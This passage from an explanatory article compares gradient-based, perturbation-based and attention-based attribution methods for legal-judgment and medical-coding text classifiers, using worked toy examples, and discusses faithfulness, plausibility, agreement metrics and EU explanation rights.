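# Gradient-based and perturbation-based explanations of legal and medical text classifiers: how well they track ground truth

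## What would it mean for an explanation of a text classifier to be true?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one or more categories, as a spam filter does. In law and medicine, researchers build classifiers that predict how a court will rule, attach diagnosis codes to hospital records or pick the likely author of a disputed letter. Nearly all recent ones are neural networks, which learned to sort from thousands of documents that people had already labelled. Nobody wrote down the rules they follow, so when a classifier predicts that an applicant will lose in court, its own developers often cannot say why. Researchers who try to explain such predictions usually give each word a score, meant to show which words drove the prediction. It is hard to check whether those scores are correct, partly because "correct" can mean several things.

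### From words to scores

The program first splits the document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network processes those numbers and produces a score between 0 and 1 for each category. People read this score as a probability, such as 0.87 for "violation". If the score passes a threshold, often 0.5, the program outputs that category's label.

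An explanation is then a second set of numbers, the attribution scores. Each score is a claim about how much a token, sentence or paragraph contributed to that one prediction. In an invented example, "detained" might score +0.21, "released" −0.12 and "the" 0.00, meaning that "detained" pushed the prediction towards a violation and "released" pushed it away. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with the high-scoring words in colour. Gradient-based methods derive the scores from the network's sensitivity to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token. Perturbation-based methods delete or mask pieces of text and record how the prediction changes. Researchers often keep only the top-scoring passages and call them a rationale, meaning a set of passages offered as the reason for an outcome. People can write rationales too, and much of the research compares these with the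 rationales derived from scores.

Two tasks are common in law and medicine. One is legal judgment prediction, which most often uses cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier receives the facts of a case and predicts whether the Court found a violation. In an invented example, an applicant spent eleven months in custody before trial while a regional court extended the detention four times, giving the same single sentence of reasons each time. A lawyer would expect a violation of the right to liberty, and a good classifier should output a high probability of one. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier for this task on a set built from 1,573 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, at about 4,300 tokens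 a case. In a harder version, the classifier predicts which articles of the Convention the applicant says the state breached.

The other task is medical coding. Hospitals record each diagnosis and procedure under a standard code, most often from the International Classification of Diseases, and the codes largely determine what the hospital gets paid. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a discharge summary, which sums up a hospital stay, for a patient who came in with severe hypertension. The right code is I10, and the evidence for it is the word "hypertension". In the annotated records the paper studied, professional coders had marked evidence for this code 133 times, but the marked text had only eight different wordings, among them "HTN" and "hypertensive". Across all codes, a piece of evidence averaged about two tokens, in documents that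 averaged around 2,000 words.

A diagnosis code can rest on one abbreviation, but a finding of a human rights violation rarely does. In the custody case, the eleven months, the four extensions and the repeated sentence together support the finding, and a lawyer would want to quote all of them. "The right words" are therefore much less clearly defined in law than in medical coding, whatever model is used.

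### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether an explanation is right may want to know which words the model used, whether an expert would cite the same words, or what ought to decide the case under the law or the coding rules. People confuse these questions without noticing because all three have the same answer when the model is good and the document is easy. For example, the model may predict the code I10 from the word "hypertension", which a coder would also underline and which does justify the code.

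An explanation that is true of the model can differ from the one an expert would give, especially on harder material. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a classifier trained on a collection of 11,000 Strasbourg judgments that accepts at most 512 tokens at a time. Roughly 80% of the documents are longer than that, so the program keeps only their first 256 and last 256 tokens. A lawyer who reads the whole case may find the decisive fact in paragraph 20, which the model never received. A true account of how the model reached its output can't include that paragraph, however good the lawyer's grounds for citing it, and an explanation that omits it will score lower in any comparison with the lawyer's choice.

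There is a smaller gap between what an expert cites and what ought to decide the label. Beckh and colleagues found a record in which a coder had marked only the phrase "in the distant past" as evidence for a personal history of nicotine dependence, although the sentence around it described seven years of smoking. The code may well have been right, but the marked words alone do not support it. Beckh and colleagues suspect a missing link to another marked phrase, or an oversight. Experts also disagree about what to mark, and one expert's marks cannot show that disagreement.

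Each question needs its own ground truth, meaning a reference answer against which to check the explanation. To establish what an expert would cite, researchers ask experts to mark passages. The closest reference for what ought to determine the label is the court's written reasoning or the coding rulebook, though lawyers often dispute the court's reasoning. No reference answer exists for what the model used, so researchers either edit the text and observe how the prediction changes, or create a case where the answer is known. In the second method, they insert an artificial feature that determines the label into the training data and train a model on it, so they know in advance what the model must rely on to succeed. However, the resulting model and data are not quite the ones used in practice.

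### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms, faithfulness and plausibility, come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process that produced the prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In law and medicine, the people who matter are experts, so plausibility in practice means agreement with what experts consider relevant.

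An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without being legally plausible, or the reverse. Suppose that in the custody case the classifier has learned to associate one regional court with violations, because nearly every complaint from that court ended in one. Deleting the court's name lowers the probability from 0.87 to 0.40, while deleting the eleven months and the four extensions barely changes it. A heat map that highlights the court's name is then faithful but legally absurd, because the name is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but has no legal bearing on it. A heat map that highlights the eleven months would satisfy a human rights lawyer, but it would be false because the prediction barely depends on them.

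The absurd heat map is more useful because it exposes a bad model, whereas the sensible one hides the fault and makes the model seem to reason like a lawyer. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. A developer can easily build such an explanation by training a second program on explanations that people wrote and having it produce similar text beside each prediction. The text will read well, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the classifier reached its result.

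Namazov and colleagues found nearly the opposite case when they ran two rationale-extraction methods on their Strasbourg classifier. The results scored well on automatic tests of faithfulness, but a legal expert rejected most of them. Some of the extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. The model may really have relied on such fragments, or the automatic tests may be too easy to pass. The expert's verdict cannot settle which, because the expert cannot see the model's inner workings either.

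Jacovi and Goldberg turn this last point into a rule that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. If people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out reference answers from people. A method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and when the model is wrong, the passage a person would mark for the right answer is a poor guide to how the model reached its own.

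Showing that people work better with the explanations also doesn't establish that the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with coloured punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every heat map would misrepresent the model. The example is contrived, but it shows that usefulness and faithfulness need separate tests.

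Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation compresses a very large calculation into a few scores, so it must lose some information, and a determined critic can always find an input on which it misleads. Users need to know how faithful a method is for their model and kind of document. This is a sensible standard, but in 2020 there was no agreed way to measure faithfulness by degree, and Jacovi and Goldberg left that as a challenge to the field.

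### Who needs which

A plausible explanation is very useful to a hospital coder, even if it isn't faithful to the model. The coder sees I10, the code for hypertension, beside the highlighted "HTN", reads the line and accepts or rejects the code. If the model actually picked the code because the note mentions a common blood pressure drug, the coder's check still holds for this patient. Faithfulness matters more to the patient, because other programs use the same codes to predict mortality and support clinical decisions. A model that relies on the drug will eventually assign the diagnosis to someone who takes it for another condition, and a tired coder may accept the error because the highlighted phrase seems vaguely related.

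A litigant who wants to contest a prediction needs the real reasons for it, since refuting a reason that played no part changes nothing. An auditor needs them too, but even the real reasons may not show whether a model is fair. El Kacemi and colleagues retrained their legal classifier with a penalty meant to weaken social stereotypes. The penalty did not reduce the differences in how the model treated demographic groups, but it did change the explanations. In all five training runs, the highest-scoring words on their own became worse at reproducing the model's prediction. An auditor who took this change as a sign that the model had become fairer, or less fair, would have been wrong. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors must measure fairness directly.

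European law has begun to require something like faithfulness, so far in disputes about credit scores. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too poor. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment. According to the judgment on BAILII, the information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the actual profiling. The Vienna court hearing her case asked whether the law entitles a person to check that such an explanation is accurate, since otherwise a company could supply a false one.

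In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation obliges the company to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data went into the decision and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is not an intelligible explanation. It may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what a perturbation-based method computes. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see. In October 2026 Germany's top civil court took a similar approach, requiring the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's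 top civil court*, 2026).

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is the other source of a duty to explain. A person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes uses in the administration of justice (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify and govern the listed systems to 2 December 2027, so the right probably has little practical effect until then. Article 86 does not require a score for each word or set a test of whether an explanation is faithful.

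### Two measures of agreement

Two statistics recur in the experiments. The F1 score compares a set of highlighted tokens with a reference set. Suppose a coder marked ten tokens, a method highlighted eight, and six appear in both. Precision is the share of the highlights that are right, 6/8 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the coder's marks that the method found, 6/10 or 0.60. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

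In this example, F1 is 0.67. The score is low if either precision or recall is low. A method that highlighted an entire 2,000-word note to catch two words of evidence would have perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.002. Researchers also use F1 to grade classifiers, comparing predicted labels with true ones. The Strasbourg classifier of Namazov and colleagues reached 0.77, where coin-flipping on evenly balanced cases would score about 0.5. Even a high F1 against an expert's marks measures only an explanation's plausibility.

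Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators after allowing for luck. If p is the share of items on which they agree and e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

so that 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Let two lawyers read 100 paragraphs and each mark ten as relevant, with five in common. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But two people who each marked ten paragraphs at random would agree on 82 on average, mostly by leaving the same ones blank, and kappa comes to 0.44. Namazov and colleagues follow a common convention in calling values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair". Small samples make kappa very unstable: when they compared a language model's verdicts with a legal expert's on 30 sets of highlights, the best kappa was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

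## How do gradient and perturbation methods score the words of a document?

An explanation method turns the classifier's output, a single number, into a separate score for each of several hundred or several thousand tokens. There are many reasonable ways to do this, and they often disagree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) applied several methods to one tweet, and some of the explanations contradicted each other. Methods can disagree without any of them having failed, because each one measures a different quantity. A model small enough to work through by hand makes the differences clear.

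Suppose a hospital note mentions high blood pressure twice, once as "hypertension" and once as "HTN", and a classifier has to decide whether the code I10 applies. Let a be 1 if "hypertension" is in the note and 0 if it is not, and let b do the same for "HTN". The model's score is

f(a, b) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The score is 1 if at least one of the two words is present and 0 if both are absent. Clinical notes often repeat a diagnosis in different words, so a real classifier trained on them can easily learn to need only one mention, even though it is too complex to write as one line of algebra.

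### The gradient at the document

The gradient is the slope of the score, meaning how fast the score rises when one input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. The slope is 1 − b for "hypertension" and 1 − a for "HTN". The note contains both words, so a and b are both 1 and both slopes are 0. If the note contained only "hypertension", the slope for that word would be 1. Adding a second mention of the diagnosis therefore lowers the first mention's slope from 1 to 0, although the prediction stays the same.

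A real network represents each token by a list of several hundred numbers, called its embedding, rather than by a single number like a. The gradient has a value for every number in every list. Computing them all takes little computation, because the software runs the network only once forwards to get the prediction and once backwards to get the slopes. The same procedure is used to train the network.

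The usual way to turn those values into one score per token is Input×Gradient, which multiplies each number in the embedding by its own gradient. The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's weight times its value is what the feature adds to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the natural counterpart of that weight in a deep network. In the example, Input×Gradient again gives each word a score of 0, since 1 × 0 = 0.

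There are two common ways to combine the products for one token. Adding them up keeps the sign, so a token can count for or against the prediction. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, known as the L2 norm:

score of token n = ‖ Xₙ ⊙ ∂f/∂Xₙ ‖₂

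Here Xₙ is the token's embedding and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If a token had only two products, +0.3 and −0.4, their sum would be −0.1 and the norm 0.5. The norm is never negative, so it shows how strongly a token matters but not in which direction. A medical coder looking for evidence of a code may not need the direction, but a lawyer would, because the facts of a case usually include some that help the applicant and some that help the state.

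The zeros in the example come from a general weakness of gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though the output depends only on x. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021) lists this problem, called saturation, among the drawbacks of gradient methods, since the gradients of a well-fitted model may all be close to zero. Very confident predictions can therefore be among the hardest to explain with a plain gradient.

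### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, gets around the flat region by measuring the slope all the way from an empty input to the real one. The empty input is the baseline, x′. The method moves in a straight line from x′ to the real input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

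IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real document. In the example, the baseline is a note with neither word, so a and b both equal α at each point on the line. The slope for "hypertension" is then 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. Its average, 0.5, is the word's score. "HTN" also gets 0.5.

Software adds up the gradients at a fixed number of points because it can't evaluate infinitely many. With 20 evenly spaced points, ending at the real note, each word in the example gets 0.475 instead of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

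The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the prediction for the real document and the prediction for the baseline. This property, called completeness, lets developers check the total. In the example, 0.5 + 0.5 equals 1 − 0. Completeness also gives each score a meaning that plain gradients lack, since a score of 0.2 is a fifth of a total change of 1. It holds only if the software adds up each token's products with their signs. Edin and colleagues apply the L2 norm to integrated gradients too, so their scores no longer add up to the change in output.

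The scores also depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for image models and an all-zero embedding, which no real word has, for text models. They argue that the zero embedding works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents a word with no importance. Edin and colleagues instead build the baseline from real tokens, keeping the usual start and end markers and putting a mask token, the model's symbol for a blank, in every position between them.

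Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero. This is easy to arrange for a diagnosis code, since an empty note supports no diagnosis, but harder for a court judgment. A classifier trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations might well output 0.5 for an empty case. If it outputs 0.87 for the custody case, the integrated gradients heat map explains only the difference of 0.37, not the full 0.87.

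The path does not have to be straight. If the method raises a from 0 to 1 before it raises b, "hypertension" gets 1 and "HTN" gets 0, because the score reaches its maximum before b changes. Every such path satisfies completeness. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which restates the theory, other paths also keep the method's remaining basic properties, except possibly symmetry, which means that two inputs with identical roles get identical scores. The original paper argued from symmetry that the straight line is the unique choice. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original paper's uniqueness claims. It gives other sets of conditions that do single the method out, but someone who doubts those conditions has no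 reason to accept the method as the only right one.

DeepLIFT also compares the document with a baseline, but in a single large step. For each component of the network, it divides the change in output by the change in input, then passes these ratios back to the words. A network can reproduce the example's four scores by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). From the empty note to the full one, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is therefore 0.5, and each word gets a score of 0.5. These scores also add up to the change in the network's output.

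Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that always produce the same output. They built such a pair:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 1 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, while integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. The objection matters if an explanation should describe the model's behaviour, which is the same in both cases, but it matters less if the explanation should show how a particular network carries out its calculation.

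### Occlusion

Perturbation-based methods need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model, including one that a company offers only as an online service. Occlusion is the simplest of them:

score of token n = f(full text) − f(text with token n blanked out)

In the example, blanking out "hypertension" leaves "HTN", and the model still outputs 1. The score for "hypertension" is therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and "HTN" scores 0 for the same reason. Occlusion works on the one-input network where the gradient failed, because changing x from 2 to 0 changes the output by 1. It fails here because either word alone is enough to keep the output at 1. Blanking out both words lowers the output by 1, but the method removes words one at a time unless the user groups them.

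Vafa and colleagues distinguish replacing a word with a blank from omitting it. Both produce texts unlike those in the training data, so some of the change in the output may come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the word. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid much of this problem by training a language model on masked text from the start, so that texts with blanks resemble its training data.

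A perturbation method can also add words instead of masking them. Vafa and colleagues start with no words, add whichever word most raises the probability of the model's own prediction, and repeat until the model makes that prediction from the chosen words alone. They designed this greedy procedure for language models that predict the next word, but applied to the example, it would select either "hypertension" or "HTN" and stop. The resulting rationale is very short and sufficient for the prediction, but it omits the other word, which would have worked just as well.

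### LIME

Occlusion changes one word at a time. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, blanks out many words at once in random combinations and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe four steps:

1. Make many copies of the document, each with a random selection of its words removed.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record its prediction.
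3. Give each copy a weight that is large if it resembles the original and small if it does not. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Choose a small number of words, K, and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the presence or absence of those words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution scores. The example has only four possible copies, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is 0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b, so each word scores 0.5. This formula is off by 0.25 in all four cases. It predicts 1.25 for the full note because a linear formula can't represent a rule under which the second word adds nothing once the first is present.

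LIME gives more weight to copies that keep more of the note's words, and this changes the scores. Suppose the full note has weight 1, a note missing one word has weight 0.5 and a note missing both has weight 0.1. The best fit now gives each word a score of only 0.2. As the weight of the note missing both words shrinks further, the scores approach 0, which is the score occlusion gives. So the choice of σ, a setting that few readers of a heat map will see, affects whether the two words look important.

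The random selection also adds variation, since a second run draws different copies and can give different scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined the uncertainty that arises when LIME fits its explanations and concluded that users should not overlook it. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that there may be no linear model that fits a classifier whose output changes very irregularly near the document. They suggest measuring how well the model fits and showing the result to the user.

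LIME can reveal serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to one that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The high-scoring words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut that its accuracy did not reveal.

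### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a group's winnings among its members. For text, a word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words to an empty document. In both of the example's possible orders, the first word added raises the score from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so "hypertension" and "HTN" each get 0.5.

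For M words, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without word i of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is a set of other words already in the document, |S| is the number of words in it, and the fraction is the share of all word orders in which exactly those words come before word i. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among explanations that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets 0, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. The result assumes a particular way of removing words, and a different way gives different Shapley values.

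To score a document with some words removed, Lundberg and Lee propose averaging the model's predictions over all inputs that share the remaining words. They call the resulting Shapley values SHAP. This average can't be computed exactly for ordinary text, because most combinations of words occur in no other document. Software therefore makes simplifying assumptions, for example that words are independent of each other, although "hypertension" and "blood pressure" are not independent in real notes. Often it simply replaces the missing words with a fixed blank.

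The number of combinations is another obstacle. A document with M words has 2^M possible subsets, which is about a million for 20 words and a number with 603 digits for 2,000 words. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by fitting a linear model to a sample of masked copies, much as LIME does, but with the weights

(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

for a copy that keeps k of the M words. With ten words, a copy that keeps nine has 70 times the weight of one that keeps five, and so does a copy that keeps only one. LIME gives nearly empty copies very little weight. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives Kernel SHAP as one case of a general scheme for approximating a model near a given input, in which the choice of masked copies and their weights defines the method. As *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports, replacing LIME's weights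 with the Shapley weights significantly changes how a method divides effects that depend on several features at once.

In the example, the Shapley weights are infinite for the full note and the empty one, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly on both. The resulting formula, 0.5a + 0.5b, is wrong by 0.5 for a note that contains only one of the words. Lundberg and Lee also describe Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small components of a network and combines them using DeepLIFT's backward rules. Deep SHAP is faster but works only on neural networks.

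Shapley values and integrated gradients agree here, but not always. In the paper that proposes integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with baseline values of 0 and input values of 1 and 3. The first number is always the smaller one on the straight path from baseline to input, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because raising either number alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

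### What 0 and 0.5 get right

The scores of 0 correctly show that deleting either "hypertension" or "HTN" alone would not change the predicted code. But "hypertension" also gets the same score as "the", so a reader would conclude that the model based its prediction on other words.

The scores of 0.5 correctly show that the two words together account for the entire prediction and contribute equally to it. But they suggest that the classifier would output 0.5 for a note with only one of the words, when it would output 1.

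A second model shows what the scores of 0.5 leave out. Suppose it assigns the code for diabetes with nerve damage only when the note contains both "diabetes" and "neuropathy", so that its score is a × b. Removing either word then lowers the score from 1 to 0. The table gives each word's score under both models, with both words present, and the computation needed for a document of n tokens. The LIME row uses the earlier weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the DeepLIFT row assumes networks built from a ReLU.

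| Method | Model needs either word | Model needs both words | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 forwards and backwards |
| Input×Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 forwards and backwards |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | usually 20 to 300 forwards and backwards |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 forwards, 1 backwards |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | n + 1 forwards |
| LIME | 0.2 | 0.8 | often thousands forwards |
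| Linear fit, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2^n forwards for every combination |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2^n forwards |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for two models that follow opposite rules. Occlusion gives the two models different scores, but these add up to 0 for one model and 2 for the other, although both models predict 1. A single number per word can't represent both how much the words matter together and whether each could replace the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features. This is a large limitation in cases like the custody example, where the facts matter in combination.

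### Long documents

Many classifiers process only part of a long document, often the first 512 tokens. Text outside that window has no embedding, so it has no gradient, and masking it does not change the output. Both kinds of method therefore give it a score of 0, which a reader may mistake for evidence that the text is irrelevant. A heat map of a truncated document should mark the part the classifier did not process.

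Truncation also makes deletion a poor way to test a word. If a program deletes one of the first 512 tokens, the later tokens move up and token 513 enters the window, so the prediction may change because of the new token. Replacing the word with a blank keeps everything else in place.

Other classifiers divide a document into blocks, process each one separately and combine the results. A typical Strasbourg case of about 4,300 tokens takes up nine blocks of 512. Gradients pass back through the combining step to every block. This design speeds up occlusion, because masking a word affects only the block that contains it and the program can reuse the results for the other eight.

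Combining the block scores can create the redundancy problem again. Suppose the model outputs the highest score of any block, and the block with "hypertension" scores 0.95 while a later block with "HTN" scores 0.93. Every token in the later block gets a gradient of 0. Masking "hypertension" lowers the output by at most 0.02, since the later block still scores 0.93. Both methods therefore understate the evidence even when they work as designed.

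Computing time often determines which methods researchers can use. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest's prediction from 5,000 masked copies in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining one prediction of a large image network, a much more complex model, took about ten minutes. Edin and colleagues report around 45 minutes for one clinical note, cut at 6,000 tokens, with LIME and Kernel SHAP on an A100, a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, their 61 test notes would take about two days for one model and more than three months for all 50 models they trained. They ran LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion on only one of those models. Results for these methods on long documents therefore tend to rest on much less evidence than results for gradient methods.

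The difference in computation is smaller when a document has many labels. One forward run gives the probabilities of all the codes, so the same masked copies can explain every code, whereas gradients must be computed separately for each code. The test notes used by Edin and colleagues had about 14 codes each, so integrated gradients with 100 steps would need 1,400 backward runs per note. Occlusion on a note of 2,000 tokens needs 2,001 forward runs, regardless of the number of codes.

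Masking larger units takes far fewer model runs. Occlusion needs only 61 runs for a judgment with 60 paragraphs, and exact Shapley values need 4,096 for a summary with 12 paragraphs. Ribeiro and colleagues use a similar approach for images, where LIME masks patches of similar pixels. For text, they treat each distinct word as the unit, so removing "hypertension" removes every occurrence of it. This solves the redundancy problem for exact repetitions, but not for "hypertension" and "HTN", which count as different words.

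If both mentions are in the same sentence, masking the whole sentence lowers the classifier's score from 1 to 0, although masking either word alone has no effect. Masking larger units therefore captures combinations of words within a unit but not repetition across units. If paragraph 14 of the custody judgment describes the four extensions and paragraph 31 repeats them, masking one paragraph at a time may give both an importance score near 0. A paragraph's importance score also doesn't show which of its 80 or 100 words mattered.

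### From token scores to paragraph scores

Lawyers usually cite paragraphs, so a program must combine its token scores into one score per paragraph before anyone can compare them with a lawyer's choice. It can add the scores, average them, take the highest, or add their absolute values. The table applies these rules to three invented paragraphs in which unlisted tokens score 0.

| Paragraph | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Highest | Sum of sizes |
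|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens at +0.004 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| B | 10 tokens, one at +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 40 tokens, one at +0.45 and one at −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

The four rules produce four different rankings from the same model and token scores. Paragraph A ranks first by sum and paragraph B by mean. Paragraph C ranks first by both the highest score and the sum of sizes, but the paragraph in second place differs between these two rules.

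Summing the token scores in each paragraph preserves completeness, so the paragraph scores still add up to the whole change in the prediction, but strong evidence on opposite sides cancels out. If paragraph C described how the court prolonged the detention and then released the applicant, it could get a low score even though a lawyer would want to see it. The mean favours short paragraphs. The highest score misses evidence spread over many words, which is common in descriptions of facts. With the L2 norm, all token scores are positive, so the sum favours long paragraphs. For example, 300 tokens with meaningless scores of 0.002 each add up to 0.6, more than a short paragraph with one decisive word at 0.25.

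Adding up the token scores in a paragraph can also give a different result from scoring the paragraph directly. Suppose a model assigns a code if any one of three words is present, and two of the words are in one paragraph and the third is in another. Each word has a Shapley value of one third, so the first paragraph's total is 0.67 and the second's is 0.33. Masking whole paragraphs instead gives each paragraph 0.5, because either one is enough for the model to assign the code. A study that compares explanations with lawyers' marks at paragraph level therefore needs to state what unit it masks and how it adds scores, so that readers can tell how far the result depends on these choices.

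### Attention weights and AttInGrad

Many medical coding models compute attention weights, which look like ready-made attribution scores. The last stage of Edin and colleagues' model compares a learned list of numbers for each code with the network's representation of each position in the note. It turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses the weighted average of the representations to compute the code's probability. *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text* (2018) used attention weights to pick out the most relevant parts of a discharge summary. According to *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), models with separate attention for each code are the most common type in medical coding because they handle long notes efficiently.

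Attention weights form a separate family because they are neither slopes nor results of experiments on the text. They show how much each position contributes to an average inside the network. Later steps determine how that contribution affects the prediction, so a position with a high weight may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged. Suppose the network represents "hypertension" and "HTN" by identical lists of numbers at this stage. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same average, and so the same prediction, as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, but the two heat maps highlight different words as the main evidence.

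Attention scores can also mislead because earlier layers of the network mix information between tokens. By the last stage, the position of a comma may hold information about the diagnosis next to it. Edin and colleagues suspect that this is why attention often gives high scores to punctuation. Attention rollout is meant to trace the mixing back through all the layers by multiplying their attention weights together, but it performed poorly on the notes they tested.

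Their own solution, AttInGrad, multiplies each token's attention weight by its Input×Gradient score:

score of token n for code j = Aⱼₙ × ‖ Xₙ ⊙ ∂fⱼ/∂Xₙ ‖₂

AttInGrad multiplies Aⱼₙ, the attention that code j gives to position n, by the Input×Gradient score for that position. Edin and colleagues had noticed that attention and Input×Gradient often made different mistakes, so a token should rank high only if both methods favour it. In an invented example, a comma with attention 0.30 and an Input×Gradient score of 0.02 gets 0.006, while "HTN", with 0.20 and 0.40, gets 0.08 and ranks above the comma. On clinical notes, AttInGrad matched coders' annotations more closely than either method alone, and Beckh and colleagues later used it in their own experiments.

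AttInGrad scores have no sign and do not add up to the prediction, so only the ranking of the tokens has a clear meaning. Because AttInGrad multiplies attention by Input×Gradient, it is also 0 whenever Input×Gradient is 0, whatever the attention weights. This happens for both words in the example with "hypertension" and "HTN". Real gradients seldom vanish completely, and the ranking may stay the same even if all the scores are tiny. But Edin and colleagues highlight tokens using one cut-off for all notes, which they chose to maximize the F1 score on a separate set. If every score for a code falls below the cut-off, the coder gets a code with no highlighted evidence.

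## Do experts agree on which passages matter?

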